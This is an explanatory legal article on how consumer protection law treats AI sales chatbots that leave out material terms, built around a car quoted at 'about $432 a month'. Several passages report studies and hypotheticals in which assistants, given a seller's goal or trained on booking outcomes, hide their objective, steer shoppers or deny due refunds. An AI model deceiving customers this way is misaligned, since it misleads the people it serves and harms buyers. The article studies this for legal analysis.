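# Consumer protection law and AI sales assistants that withhold material terms

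## How a sales chatbot can leave out a term, and which laws may apply

An AI sales assistant is a chatbot or voice agent that a business uses to answer shoppers, recommend products, quote prices or close a sale. Consumer protection law governs what businesses may tell, and fail to tell, people who buy for their own use. Most of it predates these assistants and was written with human salespeople, advertisements and paper contracts in mind. A business breaks it most plainly by stating something false, but omissions can be unlawful too, such as when a shop quotes a price without a compulsory fee. A chatbot can leave out the same fee without anyone having decided that it should, and several companies may have contributed to its reply.

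The seller is the business that offers the assistant to its customers. A vendor often supplies the software, which usually runs on a language model trained by a third company, the model maker. Car dealers are typical sellers. Cars Commerce, in *How to make the most of the AI Virtual Assistant in Conversations*, describes an assistant for dealers' websites that takes shoppers' first questions, recommends cars from the current inventory and can show estimated monthly payments. It then books a test drive or passes the shopper to a member of staff. Banks were early users of chatbots. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in *Chatbots in consumer finance*, found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used them, and estimated that about 37% of the population had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022.

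### Where the answers come from

The simpler kind of chatbot follows rules. As the CFPB explains, it uses a decision tree or a list of keywords to choose from a limited set of preset replies. If the preset reply about price leaves out a fee, every shopper who takes that path through the menu gets the same incomplete answer, and the script is proof of the omission.

A language model writes each reply anew by predicting what text should follow the shopper's question, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. The seller steers it with its own product data and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the shopper never sees. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes the parts of one working system, Javo, which Tannenbaum's company sells. The system prompt lists the offers the assistant may make, its tone and when to call in a human. A retrieval system looks up the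 site's catalogue, availability, prices and policies, and refreshes them every 24 hours. Software tools let the model check stock, fetch a policy or put an item in the cart. Finally, a filter compares any price, discount or policy statement in the reply with the site's data before the shopper sees it.

That filter is a sensible safeguard against invented prices. But as Tannenbaum describes it, it checks only what the reply contains, so a reply that gave a correct monthly payment and no other terms would pass.

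### A car at "about $432 a month"

Suppose a shopper asks a dealer's chatbot what a used car would cost, and the chatbot replies, "about $432 a month". The figure is accurate, but the reply leaves out the $18,995 cash price, the 72-month loan term, and the 14.9% annual percentage rate (APR), which is the yearly cost of credit including certain fees. It also leaves out that the payment includes a $1,495 service contract, which is an add-on (an extra product or service sold with a car).

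The arithmetic is that of any loan with level payments. Leaving aside taxes, registration and any deposit, the buyer borrows the price plus the add-on, $20,490. The monthly rate r is 14.9% divided by 12, or about 1.2417%, and the payment is

payment = amount financed × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−72)

which comes to $432.15. Running the same sum without the add-on gives the second column.

| | With the add-on | Without it |
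|---|---|---|
| Amount financed | $20,490 | $18,995 |
| Monthly payment | $432.15 | $400.62 |
| Total of 72 payments | $31,115 | $28,845 |
| Finance charge | $10,625 | $9,850 |

The buyer pays interest on the add-on for six years, so it costs about $32 a month, or $2,270 over the loan. The finance charge is more than half the price of the car.

A monthly payment of $432.15 would also repay a loan of about $18,050 at 7% over 48 months. That buyer would pay roughly $20,740 in total, about $10,400 less. A shopper who knows only the monthly payment cannot tell which of the two deals is on offer.

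### Four ways for a term to go missing

The most direct way to make a chatbot leave out a term is to instruct it to. A dealer's system prompt might tell the assistant to quote only monthly payments and never mention the interest rate. Researchers have written such prompts for experiments. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave assistants a sales objective and, in one version, ordered them to hide it and write like a neutral adviser. Such an instruction leaves a written record, which could count against the seller if a regulator or court obtains the prompt.

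Perhaps more often, the prompt tells the assistant to get the customer to book, and the model, without being told to, leaves out whatever might put the customer off. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests this distinction. In one setting, the researchers tell a customer-service agent to deny a refund that is due and give a false reason; in the other, they give it only a business objective that favours keeping the money. Before either test, they ask the same model a neutral question to confirm that it knows the refund is due, since a model that does not know the rule cannot be hiding it. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, one sentence stating the seller's goal made 14 of 15 models push the option they would not otherwise have recommended.

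The pressure to sell can come from training rather than the prompt. Tannenbaum trained Javo on pairs of sales replies taken from similar points in real conversations. In each pair, the reply marked as better came before a booking, a lead or a stated intention to buy, and the one marked as worse came before the customer stalled or left. If shoppers tend to leave on hearing "14.9%", this kind of training would teach a model not to mention it, unless something counteracted it. Tannenbaum did add 34,000 examples that teach the model to offer no discount or term absent from the site's policy and to make no claim absent from its catalogue. These examples discourage the model from making things up, but they don't tell it to volunteer an unwelcome fact.

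The assistant may also never have had the fact. For example, the dealer's inventory feed might list price and mileage, while the add-on is recorded in the finance office's software. Or the dealer might have raised a fee this morning, and the assistant's data will not refresh until tonight. Nobody meant to hide anything in either case. Loading the data does not fully solve the problem, because a model can have a fact and still leave it out, even when no one gains from the omission. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop's agent that could cancel only whole orders, not single items, and asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning this.

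Finally, the buyer may learn of the term only from the paperwork. The chat ends with an appointment, and the buyer first sees the APR and the add-on at the dealer's desk. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says in its *Car Buyer's Bill of Rights* that dealers must give buyers a document that prices items such as service contracts and shows the monthly payment with and without them. For the car above, it would show $432 with the add-on and $401 without it. By then the buyer has travelled to the dealer and may have settled on the car. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in its 1983 policy statement on deception that a seller whose first contact with a buyer is deceptive may have broken the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

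These routes overlap. A dealer who keeps the APR out of the assistant's data, knowing that the assistant will then be unable to disclose it, has in effect instructed the assistant to withhold it. The route may matter less to liability than one would expect, because the FTC noted in its *International Harvester* decision (1984) that deception law does not require proof of actual intent. It matters much more in deciding which company should have prevented the omission, and how.

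### Material terms, half-truths and pure omissions

A missing fact must first be material to be a legal problem. A material term is a fact about the deal that is likely to affect a buyer's choice, such as price, fees, interest or cancellation rights. In 1983 the FTC described material information as "likely to affect a consumer's choice of or conduct regarding a product", and California's new statute on car sales, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, uses nearly the same words. The FTC treats information about cost as material without further proof. It also presumes materiality where the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary buyer would need the missing information to judge the product. All four facts missing from the $432 quote bear directly on cost.

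A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. In *International Harvester*, the FTC used the example of Geritol, a vitamin and iron tonic. Its advertisements promised relief from tiredness but didn't mention that most tiredness has causes other than a lack of vitamins and iron. A pure omission is silence about a fact when nothing said or implied makes the silence misleading. The FTC declined to call pure omissions deceptive, partly because buyers may hold mistaken beliefs about almost anything, from the life of a garment to the salt in canned beans, and no advertisement could correct them all. It also reasoned that such silence isn't usually deliberate. Silence can still mislead when the circumstances imply something false, as when a shop sells a used article that looks new without saying it is used.

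A chatbot's silence about a term can change from a pure omission to a half-truth as the conversation goes on. An assistant that gives the dealer's opening hours and doesn't mention price has made, at most, a pure omission about the APR. Once it says "about $432 a month", it has made a claim about cost, and leaving out the other terms may make that claim a half-truth. If the shopper then asks whether that is everything and the assistant answers with a link to the booking page, the case against the seller looks stronger. Whether the chatbot has misled the shopper depends on the net impression, the overall message a reasonable buyer takes away, rather than on the literal words.

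### What each body of law asks

The same quote raises a different question under each body of law. Under deception law, the question is whether the reply was likely to mislead a reasonable buyer about something material. In the United States, this law is chiefly Section 5 of the FTC Act and the state laws against unfair or deceptive acts and practices (UDAP laws). Lending disclosure law, chiefly the Truth in Lending Act (TILA) and its implementing rule, Regulation Z, depends less on the buyer's impression. It prescribes how a business must state the cost of credit, and some of its duties arise only after what the FTC called "triggering" claims. Dealer rules require particular facts to be disclosed at particular moments. For example, under section 1784.41 of the California Civil Code, a dealer who puts a monthly payment in writing while negotiating over a specific car must also state the total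 the buyer will pay, which here is $31,115. Contract law covers what the two sides agreed and whether a misleading statement lets the buyer undo the deal or recover money. Negligence law covers whether the seller took reasonable care over information it could expect a buyer to rely on.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even when another company designed or supplies it. The CMA also says that agents must avoid misleading customers "both through what they do and do not say".

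### How much each kind of evidence can prove

California's Combating Auto Retail Scams (CARS) Act (2025), which became operative on 1 October 2026, binds car dealers even if no one has yet gone to court over it. Section 1784.41 does not mention chatbots. It refers to a dealer's "written communication", which seems to include typed chat messages, though a court could disagree. Agency rules are less secure than statutes. In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the FTC rule on which the California act is modeled, according to *California Enacts the Combating Auto Retail Scams (CARS) Act*, by the law firm Hudson Cook.

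Guidance carries even less authority. The CMA's advice on AI agents shows how the regulator is likely to read the law, but it is not legally binding, as another law firm, RPC, notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The FTC's 1983 statement was also guidance, in the form of a letter to a congressman describing how the agency understood its past cases. It gained weight the next year, when the FTC used it to decide a dispute.

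A ruling settles what happened between particular parties and gives reasons that later courts may or must follow, depending on which court issued it. *International Harvester* concerned tractors whose fuel could spurt out and catch fire. Its definitions apply to a car quote by analogy, and lawyers can dispute how well the analogy holds. A complaint that no court has tested is weaker evidence, whether it comes from a buyer or a government agency, because it records what one side says it can prove. A regulator's complaint shows which conduct the regulator considers unlawful, and sellers often change their practices for that reason alone. A settlement may end the case without anyone deciding whether the allegations were true.

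Jiang and colleagues gave the same model the same customer message with and without a seller's goal, and showed that the goal caused the change in advice. A lawsuit could rarely establish this so clearly. The companies in their 540 scenarios were fictional, though, and no customer lost money. Such experiments show what a model will do under a given instruction, but not that any dealer has written that instruction or that a judge would call the reply deceptive.

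Studies of real shoppers come closer to measuring actual harm, if they track the right outcomes. Tannenbaum's trial randomised 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites, none of which belonged to a car dealer, and tracked revenue, returns, cancellations, unsupported claims and complaints. Omitted terms are hard to detect from such figures, because a buyer who never learns that the service contract added $2,270 to the loan is unlikely to complain about it.

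## When silence counts as deception in US law

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but does not define "deceptive". The FTC gave a working definition in its 1983 policy statement, over the dissent of two commissioners. In *Kraft* (1992), a federal appeals court cited the statement with approval (Fair, 2019). Under the definition, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and the point is material. The agency does not have to find a buyer who was actually misled.

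### Applying the three-part test to the $432 quote

In the used-car example, the chatbot's answer of "about $432 a month" is an express claim about cost, and the figure is accurate. But the FTC also looks for implied claims by reading the whole exchange, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Because the shopper asked what the car would cost, the natural reading is that $432 a month pays for the car alone, but $31.53 of it pays for an undisclosed service contract. Of the four missing facts, the add-on is the easiest to use as the basis for a deception case.

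Deception is harder to prove for the missing interest rate and loan length, because "about $432" does not imply any particular rate. The FTC would have to argue that reasonable buyers treat a monthly payment as a fair guide to how expensive a deal is, and that 72 months at 14.9% makes that belief wrong. When an implied claim isn't evident from the words, the FTC requires outside evidence, such as a survey, expert opinion or testimony from buyers. It dismissed *Leonard Porter* (1976) because its staff alleged that tourists in Alaska would take unmarked souvenirs for the handiwork of native Alaskans, but brought no evidence that anyone did. The argument about the missing cash price is weaker still if the dealer's listing shows $18,995 next to the chat window, since the FTC considers whether the buyer could find the omitted fact elsewhere.

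In an old case about car loans, Ford advertised a "6%" finance plan whose true annual rate was nearly double that. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Ford Motor Co. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the court thought readers were likely to take the figure for simple annual interest, and it did not require proof that Ford acted in bad faith or that anyone was actually deceived. Unlike the chatbot, which states no rate, Ford stated a misleading one. The case shows how readily buyers draw conclusions from a partial credit figure, but not that quoting a payment without a rate is always deceptive.

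The FTC asks how reasonable consumers, who need not be experts, would understand a claim. Misleading a significant minority of them is enough to make the claim deceptive, but a few people's unreasonable beliefs, such as that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, are not. If a seller targets a particular group, the agency asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the message. A dealer whose assistant greets visitors with "Bad credit? No problem" should therefore expect the FTC to ask how people with poor credit, and perhaps few other offers, would understand the assistant's quote.

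Materiality is easy to establish here. The FTC presumes that cost matters to buyers, as do express claims and a product's purpose, safety and effectiveness. A Lumen Learning textbook describes a 1990 case in which a federal court held that newspaper job advertisements were deceptive because they gave a telephone number without mentioning that each call cost $15. A seller can try to rebut the presumption. A dealer, for example, might argue that its customers shop by monthly payment and ignore the rate. Even if that were true, the argument would not help with the service contract, which changes the monthly payment.

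None of this requires proof that the dealer meant to deceive. In *International Harvester*, the FTC explained the presumptions that make deception cases simpler to prove than other cases. A seller knows best how its claims affect sales, so a claim it makes about cost probably influences buyers. If the claim is also false, stopping it will almost certainly leave buyers better off, whatever the seller intended. Intent still matters as evidence. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller wanted to convey it, and infers materiality where it can show that the seller intended an implied claim. A system prompt that instructed the assistant to make $432 sound like the price of the car alone could therefore make a consumer survey unnecessary.

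### Evasive answers and questions nobody asks

The distinction between a half-truth and a pure omission comes from the *International Harvester* tractor case. The company had made about 1.3 million petrol tractors since 1939, and in twelve known accidents, a rate below 0.001%, fuel had erupted from a hot tank and injured someone. The FTC accepted that sellers implicitly promise that their products are reasonably fit for use. But it held that the company's silence was not deceptive, because such a rare danger did not break that promise and the company had told no half-truth.

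That reasoning limits a regulator's case against a chatbot that says nothing about money. Offering a car for sale implies that it will run, but implies nothing definite about the cost of borrowing to buy it. In a footnote, the FTC used credit terms as its example of information that is presumably material to most consumers but that sellers need not volunteer until they make certain claims. European law instead lists facts that a trader must provide.

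However, silence can mislead when the context implies something false. The FTC held in *Peacock Buick* (1975) that a dealer misled buyers by selling late-model used cars at close to list price without revealing how previous users had treated them. Some had been rental or driver-education cars. Buyers who pay nearly the new price assume that nothing in the car's past has seriously reduced its value. By the same logic, a chatbot that shows a car under the heading "no-haggle, all-in pricing" without mentioning a dealer fee has probably implied that there isn't one.

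Suppose the shopper replies to the $432 quote with "Does that include any fees or extras?" If the assistant answers "No, that's just the car", it has made a false statement and the omission hardly matters. More likely, it writes something like "Our finance team will go through all the details with you. Would Saturday at 11 work?" The dealer can argue that this reply promises an explanation later without denying that there are extras, and some shoppers would read it that way. Others would assume that an assistant able to quote a payment to the dollar would have mentioned a $1,495 extra when asked. If they are a significant minority of reasonable shoppers, the reply is deceptive. The question also strengthens the case that the extra is material, because it puts the dealer on notice that this buyer needs the answer. Even with the transcript, a regulator would benefit from testimony or a survey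 on how people understand the reply.

A buyer's failure to ask does little to help the dealer. The duty to complete a half-truth comes from what the seller has already said, and the assistant volunteered $432 as the cost of the car. A buyer does not have to question a salesperson to be entitled to a truthful answer. The failure to ask would matter only if the assistant had made no claim about cost.

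The FTC's reasons for tolerating pure omissions arguably apply poorly to chatbots. A broad duty to disclose would fill a television commercial with disclaimers, but a chatbot answers one person at a time and has room for the facts that person needs. The silence is also deliberate if the dealer's system prompt reads "never mention the APR". However, the FTC has never made an exception for interactive sellers, and it refused to leave the limits of such a duty to its own discretion because sellers could not then tell what the law required. A court that treated deliberate silence as deception would be making new law.

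### Where unfairness may reach further

Section 5 also bans unfair practices. The FTC (2003) acknowledged that before 1964 it had largely ignored the word "or" in "unfair or deceptive" and called the practices it opposed both. The FTC (1980) set out the modern test in a letter to two senators, and Congress later wrote it into the statute. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury to consumers, they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs it.

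International Harvester lost on this ground. One person had died and eleven had suffered burns, many of them disfiguring. The company's eventual warning campaign cost about $2.8 million, which the FTC thought small compared with the injuries it could have prevented. The owners' manuals told farmers not to open the fuel cap when the engine was hot, but farmers who had loosened it many times without trouble didn't know that fuel could erupt, so they could not reasonably have avoided the danger. But the FTC issued no order, because the company had already warned its customers and stopped making petrol tractors.

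A car buyer's complaint is harder to fit into the test. The service contract alone costs the buyer $2,270 over the loan, which is a real injury, and adding a line to a chat reply costs almost nothing. But the buyer will see the APR in the loan papers before signing, and a dealer will say that anyone could have avoided the loss by reading them. The buyer's best answer, like the farmers', is that a buyer can know there are papers to read without knowing that the payment already quoted includes an extra product.

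The FTC also weighed the risk that a seller required to disclose one fact may stop volunteering others. A dealer could avoid a duty to give complete quotes by forbidding its assistant to discuss price at all, leaving shoppers with less to compare.

Unfairness cases also usually need evidence of actual harm. In the tractor case, the FTC had forty years of accident reports. For chatbots, legal analysis under Section 5 can show that a given reply is unlawful, but not how many dealers' assistants give such replies or how many buyers pay more as a result.

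### Why the paperwork may come too late

The dealer's most natural defence, that every buyer receives the full terms before signing, may fail because the FTC warned in 1983 that later truth may not cure a deceptive first contact. In *Encyclopaedia Britannica* (1976), one of the cases behind the rule, salespeople misrepresented why they were at the door. The household knew they were selling encyclopedias by the time of purchase, but the deception had already got them inside.

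*Peacock Buick* is an even closer parallel to AI sales assistants. The dealer's customers signed contracts stating that they did not need credit life insurance to get a loan. The FTC still found deception, because some of them testified that salespeople's statements had led them to ignore the warning. The same argument applies almost unchanged to a chatbot selling a service contract. The chatbot's words are also logged, so nobody has to rely on a buyer's memory of them.

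Sales figures can show whether a misleading first contact is part of a pattern. In *Tashof v. Federal Trade Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1970), a shop advertised eyeglasses at $7.50 but sold fewer than ten of its roughly 1,400 pairs a year at that price. The court accepted the inference that the shop used the cheap glasses as bait and switched customers to more expensive ones. An investigator could compare an AI assistant's quotes with the signed contracts in the same way. If the assistant quotes $401 a month for the car above and nearly everyone leaves with a loan at $432 a month, the dealer would need to explain the difference.

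The FTC limited this rule by saying only that the law "may" be violated, and that whether later information cures an earlier impression depends on the circumstances. In *D.L. Blair* (1973), it excused a possibly misleading contest headline because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it. Car loan papers differ from that text, although a dealer will argue that nobody can borrow without receiving them either. A contest entrant finds the correction further down the same page, but a car buyer has already given up a day and perhaps handed over a trade-in by the time the papers arrive.

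So it is safer to put a qualification next to the claim. The FTC requires disclosures to be legible and understandable, and it has repeatedly found that fine print is not enough to correct a misleading message. In *Giant Food* (1962), it accepted that very few readers of a supermarket's advertisements would read the small type. Small type can be enough for a minor qualification, as the agency allowed in a case about microwave ovens, but a 14.9% rate is not minor. In 2013 guidance on online advertising, FTC staff added that cost information integral to a claim should not be placed behind a link.

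For a chat window, this means putting the terms in the same message as the quoted payment. Shoppers can close the window as soon as they have the figure, so a disclosure three messages later, after the booking is confirmed, reaches only those who stayed. A standing banner such as "AI can make mistakes, see dealer for details" does not help much. In the Listerine case, the mouthwash's makers admitted that it was no absolute protection against colds but still promised fewer of them, and the FTC held that the admission did not correct the message. A voice agent cannot display small print, so it must say the terms aloud.

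A reply that fixed the problem might read: "The car alone is about $401 a month, based on $18,995 over 72 months at 14.9% APR. An optional service contract would make it $432." A shopper can still be persuaded to book a visit after reading those two sentences. Lending and dealer rules may require more.

### Three states compared

Buyers cannot sue under Section 5. They can usually sue under their state's UDAP law, and states differ over what makes an omission unlawful.

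California's courts ask whether the seller had a duty to speak. In *LiMandri v. Judkins* (1997), a state appeals court listed four situations that create one: the seller owes the buyer a fiduciary duty, has exclusive knowledge of a material fact, actively conceals it, or makes a partial statement while suppressing the rest. Courts have applied the list to claims under the state's Consumers Legal Remedies Act. The $432 quote fits the last category, the half-truth. It may also fit the second, since before the paperwork only the dealer knows that the payment includes a service contract. Claims based on pure omissions tend to fail in California too. In *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a chocolate maker had no duty to disclose on its labels that child and slave labour had gone into its cocoa supply.

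The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act makes it unlawful for a seller to withhold information it knew at the time of the transaction in order to induce a purchase the buyer would not otherwise have made. The Act does not require a half-truth, so in this respect it goes further than the FTC. A dealer who orders the assistant not to mention a fee, in order to win the sale, could be liable for a pure omission. But a seller is not liable for failing to disclose what it did not know, as the Texas Supreme Court held in *Robinson v. Preston Chrysler-Plymouth* (1982), a used-car case. If the assistant leaves out the add-on because the finance office never loaded it into the data feed, the dealer knew about the add-on but may not have intended the omission. Because the statute focuses on the transaction, the dealer can also argue that it disclosed everything before the buyer signed, an argument unavailable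 under the FTC's first-contact rule.

New York follows the FTC's approach more closely. In *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995), its highest court adopted a test of whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The court added that an omission can be deceptive when the business alone has material information and doesn't provide it. The buyer must still show an injury beyond the deception itself, so someone who would have bought the same car on the same terms anyway has a weak claim.

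| | Must the seller intend to deceive? | Must the buyer have relied on it? | What a buyer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (Consumers Legal Remedies Act) | No, though the seller must generally have known the fact | Yes: with the fact disclosed, the buyer would have noticed and acted differently | Actual damages, possibly punitive damages, legal fees |
| Texas (Deceptive Trade Practices Act) | Yes, for a failure to disclose: the seller must mean to induce the sale | Yes | Economic damages, up to three times as much if the seller acted knowingly, legal fees |
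| New York (General Business Law, section 349) | No | No, but the deception must have caused the injury | Actual damages or $50, whichever is greater; limited increases for wilful violations; possibly legal fees |

Chat records should make reliance easier to prove than it is with labels or television commercials. A court often has to guess whether the buyer would have seen a disclosure, but a reply to the message that should have contained it is strong evidence that the buyer would have. California also offers sellers a defence that suits software errors. A business escapes damages if it proves that the violation was unintentional and occurred despite reasonable procedures to prevent it, and that it made an appropriate correction. A dealer who tested the assistant's quotes each week would have a stronger claim to this defence than one who never checked them.

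### The FTC's 2026 proposal on undisclosed objectives

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a theory of deception specific to AI in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's two commissioners both voted to seek comment (FTC, 2026), with a deadline of 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal with no effective date.

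AI companies have told the public, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output they can. Consumers believe this. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC relied on a figure that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking. Under the FTC's theory, a company that secretly trains a system to pursue some other objective may therefore deceive its users. The FTC's main example is a political one, in which a developer adjusts facts to correct "historical injustices", and its main target is a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

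The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy seems to cover an assistant secretly tuned to sell. In a passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC wrote that a company can avoid deception by making clear that it puts other objectives ahead of "those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". The passage does not limit those other objectives to political ones. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, reads the proposal as covering deliberate steering whatever the motive. According to the think tank TechFreedom (2026), the FTC also described truth and accuracy as "implicit objectives" in many requests to AI systems, which would presumably include a shopper's question about what a car costs.

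The difficulty is what shoppers expect. The proposal addresses companies that market AI systems, whereas a car dealer markets cars. People know that a dealer's salesperson wants to sell them one, and most would assume the same of the dealer's chatbot. ACT, an industry group, urged the FTC to judge expectations by a product's purpose, audience and use, which would probably excuse an assistant that is open about working for the shop. It would not excuse one that calls itself an impartial car-buying adviser while following instructions to promote the dealer's financing, much like the disguised assistants that Jiang and colleagues tested. The FTC hardly needs a new theory for that kind of deception, since the encyclopedia sellers had also hidden why they were talking to the customer.

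Disclosing the assistant's sales objective would not reveal the missing term either. An assistant that opens with "I'm here to help you buy from us" is honest about its purpose, but its $432 quote still omits the service contract.

The FTC's proposal does not cover ordinary errors. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the FTC distinguishes steering by design from hallucinations, which it attributes to technical and resource limits. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that a company could still deceive by understating how often its system makes mistakes. The exemption offers dealers limited protection because it concerns what AI companies promise about their products' accuracy. A wrong or incomplete quote is the dealer's own claim about the price of a car, and the 1983 test does not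 require intent for such claims.

Sales training does not fit neatly into either category. Suppose a vendor trains an assistant on conversations that ended in bookings, as Tannenbaum did, and the model learns to leave out interest rates. The omission looks like a technical flaw because nobody chose it, but rewarding bookings was a design decision. The FTC conceded in a footnote that it may be hard to draw an exact line around what counts as bias, and its examples do not resolve this case.

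The proposal's critics accept that Section 5 applies to AI. Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the agency has skipped its own rules on implied claims. He says it drew one industry-wide promise from different companies' slogans, including "Meet your thinking partner", though its 1983 statement would dismiss much of that language as puffery. It also offered no survey of what consumers expect of an AI system's training. And since the agency concedes that people expect such systems to pursue several objectives at once, he argues, it should explain which undisclosed ones are deceptive. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, complains that the agency did not identify any deceived consumer. These are good objections to a claim about "best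 output", but they have much less force against a case over the $432 quote, where the claim is specific, concerns cost, and can be checked against a contract.

The second objection concerns the FTC's authority. Sayyed points out that a policy statement is not binding and cannot override state law, and that the FTC could create a general obligation only through a formal rulemaking with hearings and judicial review. Courts may also defer to the agency less than they once did. In a 1965 case about undisclosed mock-ups in television commercials, the U.S. Supreme Court said that judges should give great weight to the FTC's view of what is deceptive. Sayyed expects judges to interpret Section 5 for themselves after the Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision.

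The free-speech objection is the most far-reaching. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), three advocacy groups argue that choices about how to train and instruct a model are protected expression, and that an official standard of accuracy would let the government punish views it dislikes. They add that forcing a company to announce an "ideological" aim would compel it to condemn itself. But they would leave the FTC its power over billing and over specific false statements that cause concrete commercial injury. An undisclosed $1,495 service contract falls within that power.

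As an alternative, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that the law might require companies to publish the system prompts of commercial AI models, since the text already exists and disclosing it doesn't force anyone to take a position. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some degree of openness about such prompts. A shopper, competitor or regulator could then check a sales assistant's prompt for an instruction never to mention the interest rate. But the prompt would not show whether an assistant had learned to omit the rate in training.

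## Laws that require sellers and chatbots to volunteer information

Suppose a shop's chatbot sells someone a sofa online without mentioning that the buyer can cancel within 14 days. If nothing in the chat suggested that the sale was final, the FTC would probably treat this as a pure omission, which it does not consider deceptive. In the European Union, the omission itself can break the law, because the right to cancel is one of the facts a seller must volunteer once it has named a product and a price.

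### Article 7 and its British successor

Article 7 of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) sets the general rule that a seller misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and if the omission is likely to lead that consumer to decide differently. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, roughly like the FTC's reasonable consumer. An omission can break the rule even if it doesn't make any statement misleading. Wording the information obscurely or giving it too late also counts as an omission, as the reference site EU Monitor explains. So does hiding a message's commercial purpose, unless the context already makes it clear.

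A rule this flexible is hard to apply in advance, so the directive adds a fixed list for what it calls an "invitation to purchase". Its preamble explains that sellers do not owe these items in every advertisement. Once there is an invitation, the following count as material unless the context already makes them apparent:

- the product's main characteristics
- the seller's identity and address
- the price including taxes, or the way the seller will calculate it, and any delivery charges
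- unusual arrangements for payment, delivery or performance
- the existence of any right to withdraw or cancel

An online marketplace must also tell consumers whether a seller is a trader. Information that other EU laws, including the consumer credit rules, require in advertising counts as material too.

Britain kept this scheme after leaving the EU and tightened it in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025. A regulator must generally still show that an omission was likely to change the average consumer's decision, but not when an invitation to purchase leaves out a listed item. The British list also includes the total price, with every fee, tax or charge that the buyer cannot avoid. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate, order redress and fine a business up to 10% of its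 worldwide turnover without first going to court.

Individual buyers have fewer remedies in Britain. The 2008 regulations that the Act replaced let them undo a purchase or recover money after a misleading statement or aggressive selling, but not after an omission alone. A 2019 amendment to the directive requires EU countries to offer remedies for any unfair practice, including omissions.

### When a chat message becomes an invitation to purchase

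The directive defines an invitation to purchase as a commercial communication that indicates a product's characteristics and price and "thereby enables the consumer to make a purchase". The EU's Court of Justice held in *Ving Sverige* (2011) that the communication doesn't have to include a way to buy, such as a checkout button, according to Lexploria's summary. A Swedish travel company had advertised trips to New York in a newspaper "from" a stated price. The court held that an advertisement only has to give readers enough information to make a decision about the product, and that a starting price can suffice.

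Two later rulings make the concept easier to apply to chatbots. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the court held that the directive protects a consumer's decision to enter a shop. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company had given a customer the wrong end date for a subscription period. The court held that one wrong answer to one customer can be an unfair practice, even if the company made an honest mistake and the customer could have checked the date. That case concerned a false statement rather than an omission, but it means that the directive can cover a reply to a single customer in a private chat.

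If a European dealer's chatbot gave the "about $432 a month" reply, the car's characteristics would be clear, because the shopper had asked about a particular car, and the figure would help the shopper decide whether to come in. The dealer's best argument would be that a monthly payment is not a price, because nobody can buy the car for $432, and nobody can work out what it costs without knowing the number of payments. But accepting this argument would let sellers escape the list by making their quotes less informative, and a court that accepted a "from" price is unlikely to allow that. The argument is even harder to make under British law, whose definition also covers information that only purports to let the consumer decide.

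If the reply is an invitation to purchase, the four missing facts fare differently.

| Missing fact | Is it on the EU list? | The dealer's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash price, $18,995 | Yes | The listing next to the chat already shows it |
| Service contract, $1,495 | Probably, as a main characteristic of what $432 buys | It is a separate product that the buyer can refuse |
| Loan length, 72 months | Not by name; the general rule or credit law may require it | The finance office will explain the loan |
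| APR, 14.9% | Not by name; the general rule or credit law may require it | The loan papers will state it |

As in the United States, the service contract is the dealer's weakest point. If every buyer must take it, the total price under British law is $20,490, and the dealer has advertised the car for less. If buyers can refuse it, the chatbot has quoted a price for two products while describing only one. The list does less about the loan. Its drafters had a purchase price in mind, and a seller could disclose every item on it without revealing that the finance charge is $10,625.

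A chatbot that only answers "Yes, we have two in red" has probably not made an invitation to purchase, because it hasn't given a price. The general rule still applies, but few people need to know an interest rate to decide whether to ask another question. If the reply links to a listing with a price, however, the listing is itself an invitation to purchase.

### Room for the terms, and time to read them

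Article 7 takes into account the limits of the medium, including space and time, and any steps the seller has taken to provide the information elsewhere. In *Ving*, the court accepted that a small advertisement may describe only some of a product's characteristics and refer readers to a website for the rest. Billboards and radio spots arguably deserve the same allowance.

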